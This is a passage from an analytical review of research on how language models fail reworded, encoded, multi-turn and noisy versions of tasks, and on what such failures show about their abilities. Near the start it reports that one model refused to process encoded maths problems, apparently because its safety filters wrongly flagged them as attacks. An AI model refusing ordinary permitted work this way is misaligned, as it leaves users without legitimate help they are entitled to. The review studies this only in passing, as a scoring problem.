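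| Group | Transformations |
|---|---|
| Substitution | "not not" inserted before adjectives and numbers; words replaced by opposites; words put in wrappers, such as "3(p)" for "p" |
| Interleaving | a second problem mixed in line by line, word by word or character by character |
| Reversal | sentences in reverse order; words in reverse order; the letters of each word in reverse order |
| Grid | text written in a zigzag across several rows; around a rectangle; back and forth along rows; up and down columns |

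A program can undo every transformation exactly. The prompt included a plain-English explanation of the rule (except for "not not", which needs none) and an instruction to reconstruct the problem before solving it.

GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Among the open-weight models, Qwen3-30B lost 47% and Nemotron-7B lost 53%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mostly because it refused to process the prompts. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the encoded text as an attack, so its score is a poor measure of its mathematical ability.

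The transformations leave the mathematics unchanged, but the model has to decode the problem before solving it, which makes the task a composition g(f(x)). Golikov and colleagues argue that the difficulty stays constant because a person with pen and paper could easily decode the text. However, decoding can be demanding for a model that works with tokens, and small copying errors add up over hundreds of characters. The model could often repair a misspelled word from the context, but not a wrong exponent.

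The results suggest that decoding caused many of the failures, although the benchmark does not score it separately. All the models did fairly well on substitutions, which need little decoding. The open-weight models did much worse when a transformation broke words into single characters, and Qwen3-30B scored 0% on the zigzag and on character-by-character interleaving. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along rows and 65% when it ran up and down columns, while Qwen3-30B's score fell from 16% to about 1%. The mathematics is the same in both layouts, but to read a column the model has to pick single characters out of many different rows.

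The token limit may also have lowered some scores. Models had 32,000 tokens for decoding and solving together, and a run that reached the limit counted as a failure. Nemotron-7B used 27,000 tokens on average on the rectangle and never got the right answer, so many of its runs probably reached the limit. The limit explains less of Qwen3-30B's failure on the columns, because the model used only 13,000 tokens on average there.

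### Several problems in one reply

Golikov and colleagues removed decoding from the test by giving models several ordinary AIME problems in one prompt, telling them the problems were unrelated, and scoring only the last. All five open-weight models (7 to 120 billion parameters) did worse on the last problem when they had to solve others first. The commercial models declined less, but because of cost they were tested only on prompts with one or four problems.

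Golikov and colleagues attribute the decline to "intra-query attention dilution", meaning that the model keeps attending to its earlier solutions while it works on a new problem. They measured this in three of the open-weight models, using prompts with three other problems before the target. For each token t of the final solution, they added up the attention weights A(t, j) that a head gave to all the tokens j in a region R:

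share of R = Σ A(t, j), summed over the tokens j in R

They then averaged the shares over heads and tokens. In the middle and later layers, the three earlier problems and their solutions received 10% to 16.5% of the attention. The opening instructions received up to 32.9% on average.

These figures look low given how much of the text the earlier problems occupy. If the four solutions are equally long, the first three make up about 86% of the problem text on average while the model writes the fourth, so heads that spread their attention evenly would give them about 86% of it. A share of 10% to 16.5% suggests that the heads mostly attend to the right problem.

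A large share of the attention weight also does not prove a large effect. A head's contribution to the residual stream depends on the information it fetches as well as on the weights, which must sum to one even when there is nothing useful to fetch. Heads often put the surplus weight on the first few tokens, which researchers call an attention sink. Golikov and colleagues use this idea to explain the weight on the instructions, but some of the weight on the earlier problems could have just as little effect.

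Above all, they measured attention without changing it. A direct test would stop the heads from attending to the earlier problems during the final solution and check whether accuracy recovered. If it did not, another cause would be more likely. The model might reason less thoroughly on later problems, or it might perform worse after tens of thousands of tokens of any kind. It might also run out of tokens, since four problems share a limit of 128,000, or 32,000 each. Putting unrelated prose of the same length before the last problem would help separate the effect of earlier reasoning from the effect of length.

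### Irrelevant text and long histories

Irrelevant text around a task also tends to affect weaker models more. *GSM-Noise* adds noise, such as irrelevant details, to school maths problems and finds that this can impair the reasoning of open models such as Llama and Qwen, while closed models are more robust.

*MIRAGE* (2026) finds a similar divide in personal assistants that must use evidence from earlier in a conversation. It tested 100 questions in three states of the conversation, including one with a long history and one in which software had condensed that history. GPT-5 based its answer on the right evidence in all three states for 76 questions. On the study's measure of degradation, GPT-5 scored 3.4% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 11.8%, compared with 43.1% for Qwen3-VL-30B and 98.1% for Qwen3-VL-4B.

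Tools may explain part of the commercial models' stability. GPT-5 looked up evidence with a tool in a quarter of its recorded calls after compaction, so it did not have to rely on attention alone. The open models could sometimes recover as well. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 26 questions after compaction that it had failed with the long history, so it could use the evidence when it was easier to find.

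### Instructions spread over several messages

People often leave details out of a request and add them later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how this affects 15 models. They split 600 instructions into pieces, and GPT-4o-mini played a user who revealed at most one piece per message. In one maths problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he will take to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the figures one at a time.

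Splitting an instruction also rewords it, so as a control, Laban and colleagues listed all the pieces in a single message. The table shows the average scores of GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the study.

| Task | Original instruction | Pieces in one message | Pieces over several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
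| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all the models, scores with the single list were 95.1% of the original, so rewording did little harm. Scores in the conversation were only 61% of the original, and even a conversation of two messages was enough to lower them. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the others.

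A conversation also gives the model several attempts at the task, whereas a single message allows only one. In the conference version of the paper, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) point out that they scored each conversation by its best attempt. If anything, this makes the measured drop too small.

Laban and colleagues found that models tended to guess missing details, propose a full solution too early, and then build on it even after the user had supplied those details. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the problem to the model's understanding of what the user wants, which it must keep inferring and updating. The two accounts are compatible, because an early guess is partly a guess about what the user wants.

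The task is arguably not the same until the user has revealed everything. Another condition in the study removes this difference by ending the conversation with a message that repeats all the pieces. The last message then contains the whole task, and only the earlier conversation differs from the control. GPT-4o scored 90.9% with the pieces in a single list and 76.6% with the recap, even though the conversation had given it extra attempts. GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4% and 66.5%. This is some of the clearest evidence that context alone can make a model fail a task it can do.

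### Ability and reliability in conversations

Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times to find out whether models had lost the ability to do the task or had merely become less reliable. For each instruction they calculated

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude fell by 16% on average in conversations, while unreliability rose by 112%. The paper concludes that most of the drop in performance comes from unreliability. But for the four tasks scored as right or wrong, these measures are biased towards that conclusion. Suppose a model succeeds in nine of ten runs with a single message and in five of ten in a conversation. With the usual formula for percentiles, its aptitude is 100 both times, and its unreliability rises from 10 to 100. Aptitude would stay at 100 even if only two runs succeeded. A steady aptitude therefore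 shows that the model can still sometimes do the task, but not that it remains nearly as good at it.

Random token sampling explains only part of the unreliability. When Laban and colleagues set the temperature to zero for both the model and the simulated user, unreliability remained at about 30 points in conversations but fell to 6.8 for GPT-4o-mini and 2.8 for GPT-4o with a single complete instruction. Small differences early in a conversation can lead to different guesses, and later messages build on those guesses.

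### Conversations with newer models

The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on newer models and found a drop of 33% instead of 39%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The article says the new test compared several messages with a single list, whereas the 39% was relative to the original instruction. Measured against the list, the 2025 drop of 39% would have been about 36%, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

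In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) found smaller losses on factual questions that need two to four hops. They tested ten models with retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the prompt. They scored each answer by its overlap with the correct one. The table separates the points lost to rewording from those lost to spreading the pieces over several messages. A minus sign means the score rose.

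| Retrieval method | Score on original question | Lost to rewording | Lost to separate messages | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| BM25 | 36.5 | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
| HippoRAG2 | 50.6 | 7.1 | −0.3 | 6.8 |
| HippoRAG | 45.6 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |

BM25 searches for matching words, so a reworded question can lead it to the wrong documents. HippoRAG first has a language model extract the names from the question, which probably protects it from rewording. On average across the seven retrieval methods, rewording caused the whole loss, and separate messages recovered about half a point.

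That does not make conversation harmless, because each new message also triggers another search and allows another answer. Handa and Azad found that models scored 11.6 points lower in the conversation even when the search had found every relevant passage both for the original question and during the conversation. This gap includes the effect of the new wording on the model itself, but missing documents cannot explain it.

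Newer models differed widely. GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest on both the original questions and the conversations, but lost 5.4 points between them. Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7 points, although its results varied nearly twice as much from run to run.

Training can remove most of the gap. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to imitate, in conversation, their own behavior when given all the information at once. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. No stronger model supplied the answers, so the training mostly taught the models to use abilities they already had in conversation.

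These simulated users add information but never change their minds. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tests frontier models with users who clarify, reject or revise what they asked for, and compares each conversation with a single message containing the same request. The models performed worse in the conversations, and the loss persisted or grew in longer ones.

Without such a control, a drop in scores over several turns is hard to interpret. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, but the follow-up was a different question and may have been harder.

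### Errors in the model's own reasoning

For a reasoning model, the context includes everything it has written so far. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted the reasoning of nine open-weight models, changed it and let each model continue. They used 600 maths, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all the models had already solved, so a later failure would not simply mean the problem was too hard.

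Von Recum and colleagues tested seven changes to a model's reasoning. Two were meant to be harmless, a correct step by another model and a paraphrase of all the reasoning so far. Two added noise, either random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other three inserted a wrong step, a false mathematical "fact" or the opening of a chain of thought about something else. The researchers made each change at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through the reasoning, and had the model continue eight times from each point. They counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight answers were correct.

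The models recovered in most cases, and larger models did so more reliably. One model, after a paragraph about slavery and the American Civil War, wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number and returned to it. Early changes did more damage than late ones. Even after five wrong steps in a row, with reasoning in between, the strongest models were right more than 99% of the time.

Recovery depended mainly on the model that continued the reasoning. When QwQ-32B took over from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it was robust on 97.1% of the problems. When the small model took over from QwQ-32B, it was robust on 67.1%, hardly better than the 65.3% it achieved with its own reasoning.

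These results seem to conflict with those of Laban and colleagues, who found that models did not recover from a wrong turn in conversation. One likely reason is that von Recum and colleagues left the complete problem at the top of the prompt, where the model could check its work against it. In a conversation, the model makes its first guess before it has all the facts and must later piece the task together from several messages. The errors von Recum and colleagues inserted were also short, and each model had already solved the problem once.

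The models used extra tokens to recover. The Wikipedia paragraph lengthened their reasoning by 53% to 665%, depending on the model. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus wrote about five times as much even after a correct step by another model. The interruption itself probably explains part of Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus's increases, because von Recum and colleagues compared its output with the original reasoning, not with reasoning they had stopped and restarted unchanged.

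The supposedly harmless paraphrase reduced accuracy the most consistently. It also shortened the reasoning of seven of the nine models by 22% to 62%. Von Recum and colleagues attribute this to the loss of phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". About 15% of sentences in unaltered reasoning expressed doubt, but after a paraphrase, fewer than 8% did, both in the rewritten text and in what the model wrote next. The model seems to have continued in the more confident style and checked itself less.

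Another experiment tested this explanation by adding the word "Wait" after each change. On the logic problems, this raised the share of problems on which models were robust by 20.5 percentage points after an early switch to an unrelated topic, but by only 3 points after an early paraphrase. Prompting doubt can therefore help a model recover, but adding one word does not show how much of the paraphrase's effect came from lost doubt. The paraphrase also changed the structure of the reasoning and may have dropped useful details, although von Recum and colleagues checked 100 examples for changes in meaning.

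### Agents

An agent is a model that works in several steps and can use tools such as a search engine or a booking system. *AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) compares changes to the words of an agent's task with changes to its presentation. The word changes are paraphrases and synonyms, which the paper calls "meaning-bearing" because they replace words that carry the content. The presentation changes reorder sentences, alter the layout or insert an irrelevant sentence. All five changes are supposed to leave the correct answer the same.

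They recorded how often an agent's answer to the changed task differed from its answer to the original, whether or not either was right:

Δ = rate of changed answers after rewording − rate after presentation changes

Zhang and Guo compared two kinds of edit of similar size across 68 combinations of model, benchmark and method of working. Δ, the difference in consistency between the two kinds, averaged 19.69 percentage points, but it does not measure a loss of accuracy. Run-to-run variation cannot easily explain the difference, because chance should change answers about equally often after both kinds of edit.

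Faulty rewrites are a more serious concern. If some paraphrases altered the question, agents were right to change their answers, which would inflate Δ. A model with only 3 billion parameters wrote the paraphrases and synonyms, and a model with 7 billion checked that they had the same answer. Fixed rules made the presentation changes and preserved every number. When a different model reviewed a sample of the judging, it agreed only moderately with the original judge (Cohen's κ = 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). With the second model's judgements, Δ was positive in only 20 of 36 combinations.

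The effect was also much smaller without the Qwen models, with a Δ of 11.1 points. On a new model that Zhang and Guo had kept out of the main analysis, Δ was about 1 point where they expected a clear effect and 0.4 points where they did not. Some of their figures are also hard to reconcile. Only 4 of the 68 combinations in the main analysis lack a positive gap, yet a later table lists 28 combinations from the original models, 14 of which lack one. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size remains uncertain.

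The tasks were maths problems and factual questions, so they give little idea of how agents cope with unreliable tools or users. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added both kinds of unreliability to longer tasks and tested 24 models. Their "user noise" includes vague or contradictory instructions and changes of topic, and their "tool noise" includes failed calls, missing data and false results. Performance fell by 20.8% on average. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, GPT-5.2 completed 81% of the tasks without noise, 72% with user noise and 61% with tool noise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking completed 73%, 65% and 57%.

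Wang and colleagues tuned their noise generator to do as much damage as possible to o3 while keeping the tasks solvable, so these drops were measured under hostile conditions. Much of the noise also adds work instead of only changing the context. An agent that receives a false result, for example, has to detect the error and find the right information some other way. Redundant text is closer to a pure change of context, and redundant output from tools did relatively little harm. The most damaging tool problem was failed calls, and the most damaging user problem was contradictory instructions.

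Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning does not make agents more robust, and that reasoning models often treat noise as a meaningful clue. Their results for tool noise on τ²-bench do not fit this well, because six of the eight models they tested with and without thinking lost a smaller share of their score with thinking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, lost 22% with thinking and 32% without. Most models also lost more when the noise came in the middle of a task than at the beginning or end. Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent is cautious at first and has few choices left near the end, but in the middle it acts more readily on what it has already gathered.

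## Whether a failed variant shows a missing capability

GPT-4 solved one version of the Alice puzzle almost every time and another almost never. It is tempting to conclude that GPT-4 could not reason about families at all. The argument behind such conclusions has three premises:

1. The variant needs the same reasoning as the original and is no harder.
2. The model genuinely fails the variant.
3. A model with the capability would not fail it.

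If all three are true, the model lacks the capability. In practice each is true only to some degree, and one weak premise can make a failure very weak evidence. Suppose a model with the capability would fail a variant 5% of the time, and a model without it 60% of the time. One failure then multiplies the odds that the capability is missing by 12. Now suppose both models garble the format of a quarter of their answers, and the tester marks those answers wrong. Their failure rates rise to about 29% and 70%, and one failure multiplies the odds by only 2.4.

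### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's use of it. Someone who loses track of a long sentence has made a performance error but still knows the grammar. A model can likewise give a wrong answer because it lacks a method or because it makes a mistake in applying one it has.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, similarly separate planning, which is deciding what steps to take, from execution, which is carrying them out. They gave models a list of words, each with a number. In every turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total, so there was nothing to plan and no fact to recall. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but without written reasoning it made a mistake within 15 turns in more than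 half of its runs.

The model's accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on. Its own earlier errors caused part of the drop. Accuracy fell further when Sinha and colleagues planted errors in the earlier turns than when they made those turns correct. Reasoning models did not have this weakness. GPT-5 with thinking could execute more than 2,100 steps in a single reply, and Claude 4 Sonnet could execute 432.

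Anyone can defend a model by calling every failure a slip rather than a missing capability. To make that claim testable, they have to name a condition under which the failure should disappear, such as the model being allowed to write out its steps. The condition must not give the model the method it may lack.

The answer also depends on whether a tester wants to know if a model can succeed in at least one wording or in every wording. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tests for success in at least one wording on multiple-choice questions. It rewrites each answer option in several ways and scores the option by the version the model rates most probable. Crediting a model for any success among many attempts would normally reward guessing, since ten random guesses among four options include the right one 94% of the time. This method avoids the problem by giving the wrong options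 the same number of rewordings. A model that passes such a test can still be unreliable for users, who may choose a wording that doesn't work.

### New numbers in school maths problems

Writing a variant that is as difficult as the original problem is harder than it looks. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They tested 25 models, and 21 scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the new versions. Scores fell less when only the names changed than when the numbers changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models of the time could not do genuine logical reasoning and instead imitated steps from their training data.

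The table gives the percentage correct for some of the models. The last column is for a second test, in which each problem had an irrelevant clause added.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 10.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B (chat version) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B (chat version) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
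| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers made almost no difference to the scores of GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. The score of o1-preview fell by 3.3 points, but this could easily be chance, because a score of 96% on 100 problems has a standard error of about 2 points (√(0.96 × 0.04/100)). Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in 2025 that Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated the score on the original problems as exact in their significance test. Mirzadeh and colleagues now accept that the drops are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

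They do not accept those assumptions. In their view a solver who has understood a problem should get it right whatever the characters are called, so that

P(renamed version right | original right) = 1

Gemma 2 9B did not meet this standard. Looking at individual problems is a good idea, but requiring a probability of exactly 1 allows no slips. Mirzadeh and colleagues assert that people rarely slip on such problems, but they did not test any people.

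Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models using a statistical method that accounts for differences in problem difficulty. Only 8 showed a significant change in performance, even without correcting for the number of models tested. They also found that the new versions of the problems contain larger numbers than the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues had checked for this and judged the increase too small to matter, because Gemma 2 9B could add numbers of that size almost perfectly. But when Długosz and colleagues accounted for number size, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

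Of the remaining drops, Phi-2's was probably due to weak arithmetic, because the model did worse on the new versions when it worked in prose but not when it wrote a program and left the arithmetic to Python. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, a model trained for mathematics, Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation except patterns learned from the training data. A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, because 100 original problems are too few to detect a small drop. All 20 models are also old and have fewer than 30 billion parameters.

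*GSM-SEM* (2026) reports results for somewhat newer models on its own altered versions of GSM8K. Grok 3 lost 1.1% on unfiltered variants, a drop that could be due to chance, and 14.0% under the strictest filter. GPT-4.1 lost 2.8% without a filter and 12.2% under the strictest one. The size of the drop therefore depends heavily on which variants a tester includes.

### Five small kiwis

The statistical criticism does not apply to the test with irrelevant clauses, where GPT-4o lost more than 30 points. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

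The clause changes neither the answer nor the arithmetic, but the solver has to decide whether it matters. People learn at school that every number in a maths problem is there for a reason, and a pupil might well subtract the five kiwis too. Without human scores, nobody can tell how much harder the clause makes the problem. The evidence against the models is that solved examples did not reliably help. When Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved versions of the same problem, without the clause, in the prompt, some models improved considerably, but others still failed about as often as before.

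These models could do the calculation but were bad at ignoring a plausible distraction. Users need models that can ignore distractions, but this failure doesn't justify concluding that the models cannot reason.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

A wrong result counts as a failure only if the task has a solution and the model had room to write it down. Critics of *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) questioned whether its tests met these two conditions. The paper tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river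 in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present.

Shojaee and colleagues found that accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzles passed a certain size, which was around eight disks (255 moves) for the Tower of Hanoi. The models began to write less reasoning close to that point, although they had plenty of tokens left. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

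*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. At most five pairs can cross in a boat that holds three, but Shojaee and colleagues had scored models as failing on puzzles with six or more. They have since dropped these cases. They reply that models mostly failed from three pairs upwards, and that the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve.

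That early failure may be specific to the models tested. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles. The model had little trouble when the boat held two people, a size that works for at most three pairs, and it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat held four. It struggled with four or five pairs when the boat held three, where few sequences of moves work.

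Lawsen also objects that some solutions are too long for the token limit. A move takes about 10 tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not 13. Eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit. He suggests that models stop before the limit forces them to, and cites a model that wrote it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

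The errors don't fit this explanation well. Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. A model that only stopped early would leave an incomplete but correct list. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also asked Gemini for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position, so that no reply had to be long. Gemini still failed at around eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reran the puzzle with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models, and no reply reached the 30,000-token limit.

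Nor can a constant error rate explain the collapse. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. If "nearly perfect" means 95%, its success rate per move was about 99.83%, and at that rate it would solve eight disks 66% of the time:

0.95^(255/31) ≈ 0.66

Instead, almost none of the solutions in its reasoning were correct for puzzles with eight or more disks. Its error rate per move must have risen with the size of the puzzle, much as Sinha and colleagues found with running totals. Randomness in choosing tokens did not cause the failures either, since DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles with normal sampling and none with the temperature at zero.

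When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they nearly always got it right, though he ran few trials. Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm in the prompt and found that it did not help. These results are consistent, because the models could state the method but could not carry it out over hundreds of moves. Shojaee and colleagues consider carrying it out part of reasoning, and compare a model that uses tools to a student who wants software to do the integrals in an exam. Sinha and colleagues regard it as a separate ability. The failure matters to a user who needs every move written out correctly, but not to one who only wants a program.

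A larger system can also have a capability that the model inside it lacks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system built from language-model calls that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake.

### Answers in the wrong form

Some failures come from how the answer is scored. For *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, Liu and Meng (2026) wrote 150 requests, many of which asked for a bare label or a single choice, and made five variants of each. Five small models often answered the variants in conversational prose, even at temperature zero. An exact-match scorer marks such replies wrong even when they contain the right answer.

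Liu and Meng searched the replies to variants of these requests for the right label and found it in only about 22%, so better text matching would recover the label in only a minority of cases. The other 78% or so did not use the expected answers at all. Those replies failed to follow the instruction, and they don't show whether the model could have chosen the right label. The same difficulty arises with empty answers, many of which Llama 3 8B returned when Długosz and colleagues changed the layout of the solved examples, and with refusals, such as Claude Opus 4.6's refusals of encoded maths problems.

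Benchmarks differ in how they score unreadable answers. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) marks them wrong when it tests commercial models. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) passes unreadable multiple-choice answers to a language model and leaves out any that this model cannot resolve. If a tested model gives 80 right answers, 5 wrong ones and 15 unreadable ones, it scores 80% under the first rule and 94% under the second if all 15 are left out. Leaving answers out can inflate a model's score, because the model may break the answer format most often on the questions that are hardest for it.

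Exact matching can also reject correct answers. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, originally rejected "the entire limb" because the answer key had "entire_limb". Once the prompt listed the permitted answers for such questions, every model's score rose by 0.3 to 4.8 points. Part of the rise may be because recognising an answer in a list is easier than producing it.

### Slips by people and by models

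People who have an ability still make mistakes. In Lake and Baroni's test with invented languages, human participants gave the answer that followed the rules only about four times in five. Song and colleagues describe biases that models share with people, including framing effects and anchoring, in which early information influences a later judgement too much. Failing an equivalent question therefore does not prove that a solver cannot reason, because by that standard most people could not reason either.

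Not every failure can be excused as a slip that people would also make. Song and colleagues report that outdated information earlier in a text interferes with recall of newer information far more in models than in people. Slips should also be occasional, but GPT-4 failed the hard version of the Alice puzzle in nearly all of 60 runs, which would practically never happen if it could solve that version 90% of the time. Its failure was systematic, though the control questions don't show which step it got wrong.

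The third premise therefore needs a weaker form, in which a model with the capability fails rarely and in no consistent pattern. Testing this requires repeated runs.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose that a tester wants to know whether a rewording has lowered a model's success rate from 90% to 80%, and runs each version n times. The difference between the two observed rates has a standard error of

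√(0.9 × 0.1/n + 0.8 × 0.2/n) = 0.5/√n

By the usual convention, the tester accepts a drop as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true drop has to equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors:

0.1 = 2.8 × 0.5/√n, so √n = 14 and n = 196

The tester needs about 200 runs of each version, or 400 in all. Smaller tests will usually miss the drop.

| Runs of each version | Standard error of the difference | Chance of detecting the drop |
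|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 points | 17% |
| 50 | 7.1 points | 29% |
| 100 | 5 points | 52% |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 81% |

Shojaee and colleagues used 25 runs per puzzle, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used 10. That is enough to detect a fall from nearly 100% to nearly zero, but too few to reliably detect a fall of ten points.

Four hundred runs still concern only one pair of wordings. A claim about a whole class of tasks needs many different items, and 50 versions of one problem are no substitute for 50 problems. With one run per item and version, the tester can count flips, in which the model gets the original right and the variant wrong, and compare them with changes in the other direction. If there are b flips and c reverse changes, then

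z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

and a value above 1.96 is significant. Take 100 items on which accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. With 10 flips and no reverse changes, z is 3.2, which is strong evidence. With 20 flips and 10 reverse changes the drop in accuracy is the same, but z is 1.8, and chance remains a plausible explanation.

Some flips will occur by chance, as with a question and its negation, and scores that require success on several paraphrases magnify this. A model with 90% accuracy gets six independent attempts all correct only 53% of the time. *FormInv*, which tests mathematical reasoning with about six paraphrases per theorem, found that this compounding explained most of the differences in consistency between nine models. Consistency was still about 9 points higher than independent errors would produce, so the failures tended to cluster on particular theorems.

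A tester limited to one run per prompt, as in Brittlebench, can have the model always pick its most probable token, as *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) does. But then a small change in probability can reverse the answer. If rewording a yes/no question lowers the probability of "yes" from 51% to 49%, the model goes from always answering "yes" to always answering "no".

### When the original success is the suspect

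A gap between original and variant can also mean that the original score overstated the model's ability. Benchmark questions circulate online, so a model may have been trained on them and their answers, which researchers call contamination. Navarro Carranza, in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, looked for signs of contamination by paraphrasing the ARC science questions. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B both scored lower on the paraphrases.

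A drop in accuracy on reworded questions could come from memorisation, clumsy paraphrases or ordinary sensitivity to wording. A better test would apply the same rewriting to questions written after the model's training ended. If accuracy fell by 8 points on the old questions and 6 on the new ones, memorisation could account for only 2 of the 8 points. The test can also miss contamination, because a model may recognise a familiar question in new words, as the programming models did when most of a LeetCode problem had been removed.

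Shojaee and colleagues report that reasoning models did worse on the 2025 AIME competition than on the 2024 one, whereas human contestants did better in 2025. The newer problems were therefore probably no harder, and the models may have seen the older ones in training. However, the two competitions contain different problems rather than paraphrases of the same ones, and problems that are easier for people may not be easier for models.

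Even proof of contamination would not show that the capability was missing, because a model that has seen the answers may also be able to work them out. Its score on those questions is not evidence either way, so the tester needs new ones.

### Open theorems and ordinary tasks

By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to settle for decades. A general claim that such systems cannot reason is no longer credible, whatever was true of the models tested in *GSM-Symbolic*, and failures on variants of school problems do not change that. A failed variant can still support a claim about a particular model and a particular kind of task, if the task was fair, the answer was readable and the failure recurs.

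The proofs are little evidence of invariance, because a system only has to succeed once to prove a theorem. It can make many attempts if a proof checker discards the bad ones. A system that succeeds in one attempt out of 1,000 will find a proof within 5,000 independent attempts 99% of the time. Invariance requires success in every ordinary wording. Someone who asks a model about a bill or a prescription usually asks once, in whatever words come to mind, and has no checker to reject a wrong answer.

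## Local and global failures

A common view is that when a model keeps failing a fair variant, the failure is global, meaning that it comes from how the whole model handles the input and not from one faulty part. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) gives a typical version of this view. It conjectures, but does not test, that equivalent wordings trigger different attention patterns and learned associations, so that several interacting mechanisms probably cause the unstable answers.

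People call a failure global for three reasons. It may recur across a whole class of variants, such as every sum written in words. It may be compositional, meaning that the model passes each part of a task alone but fails the combination. In the strict sense, a failure is global if researchers cannot restore the right answer by replacing the values of a small set of the model's components, and local if they can.

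Arguments for global failure tend to combine all three meanings. Models fail under many kinds of rewording, reframing and changed context. They often succeed on the parts of a task, as they did on the control questions for the Alice puzzle, and the coverage principle explains how a learner could know every piece and still have no basis for combining some of them. Changing the values at a single place inside the model often fails to restore the right answer, and training on altered problems has not made models generally invariant to such changes. This evidence seems to imply that no particular part of the model causes the failures.

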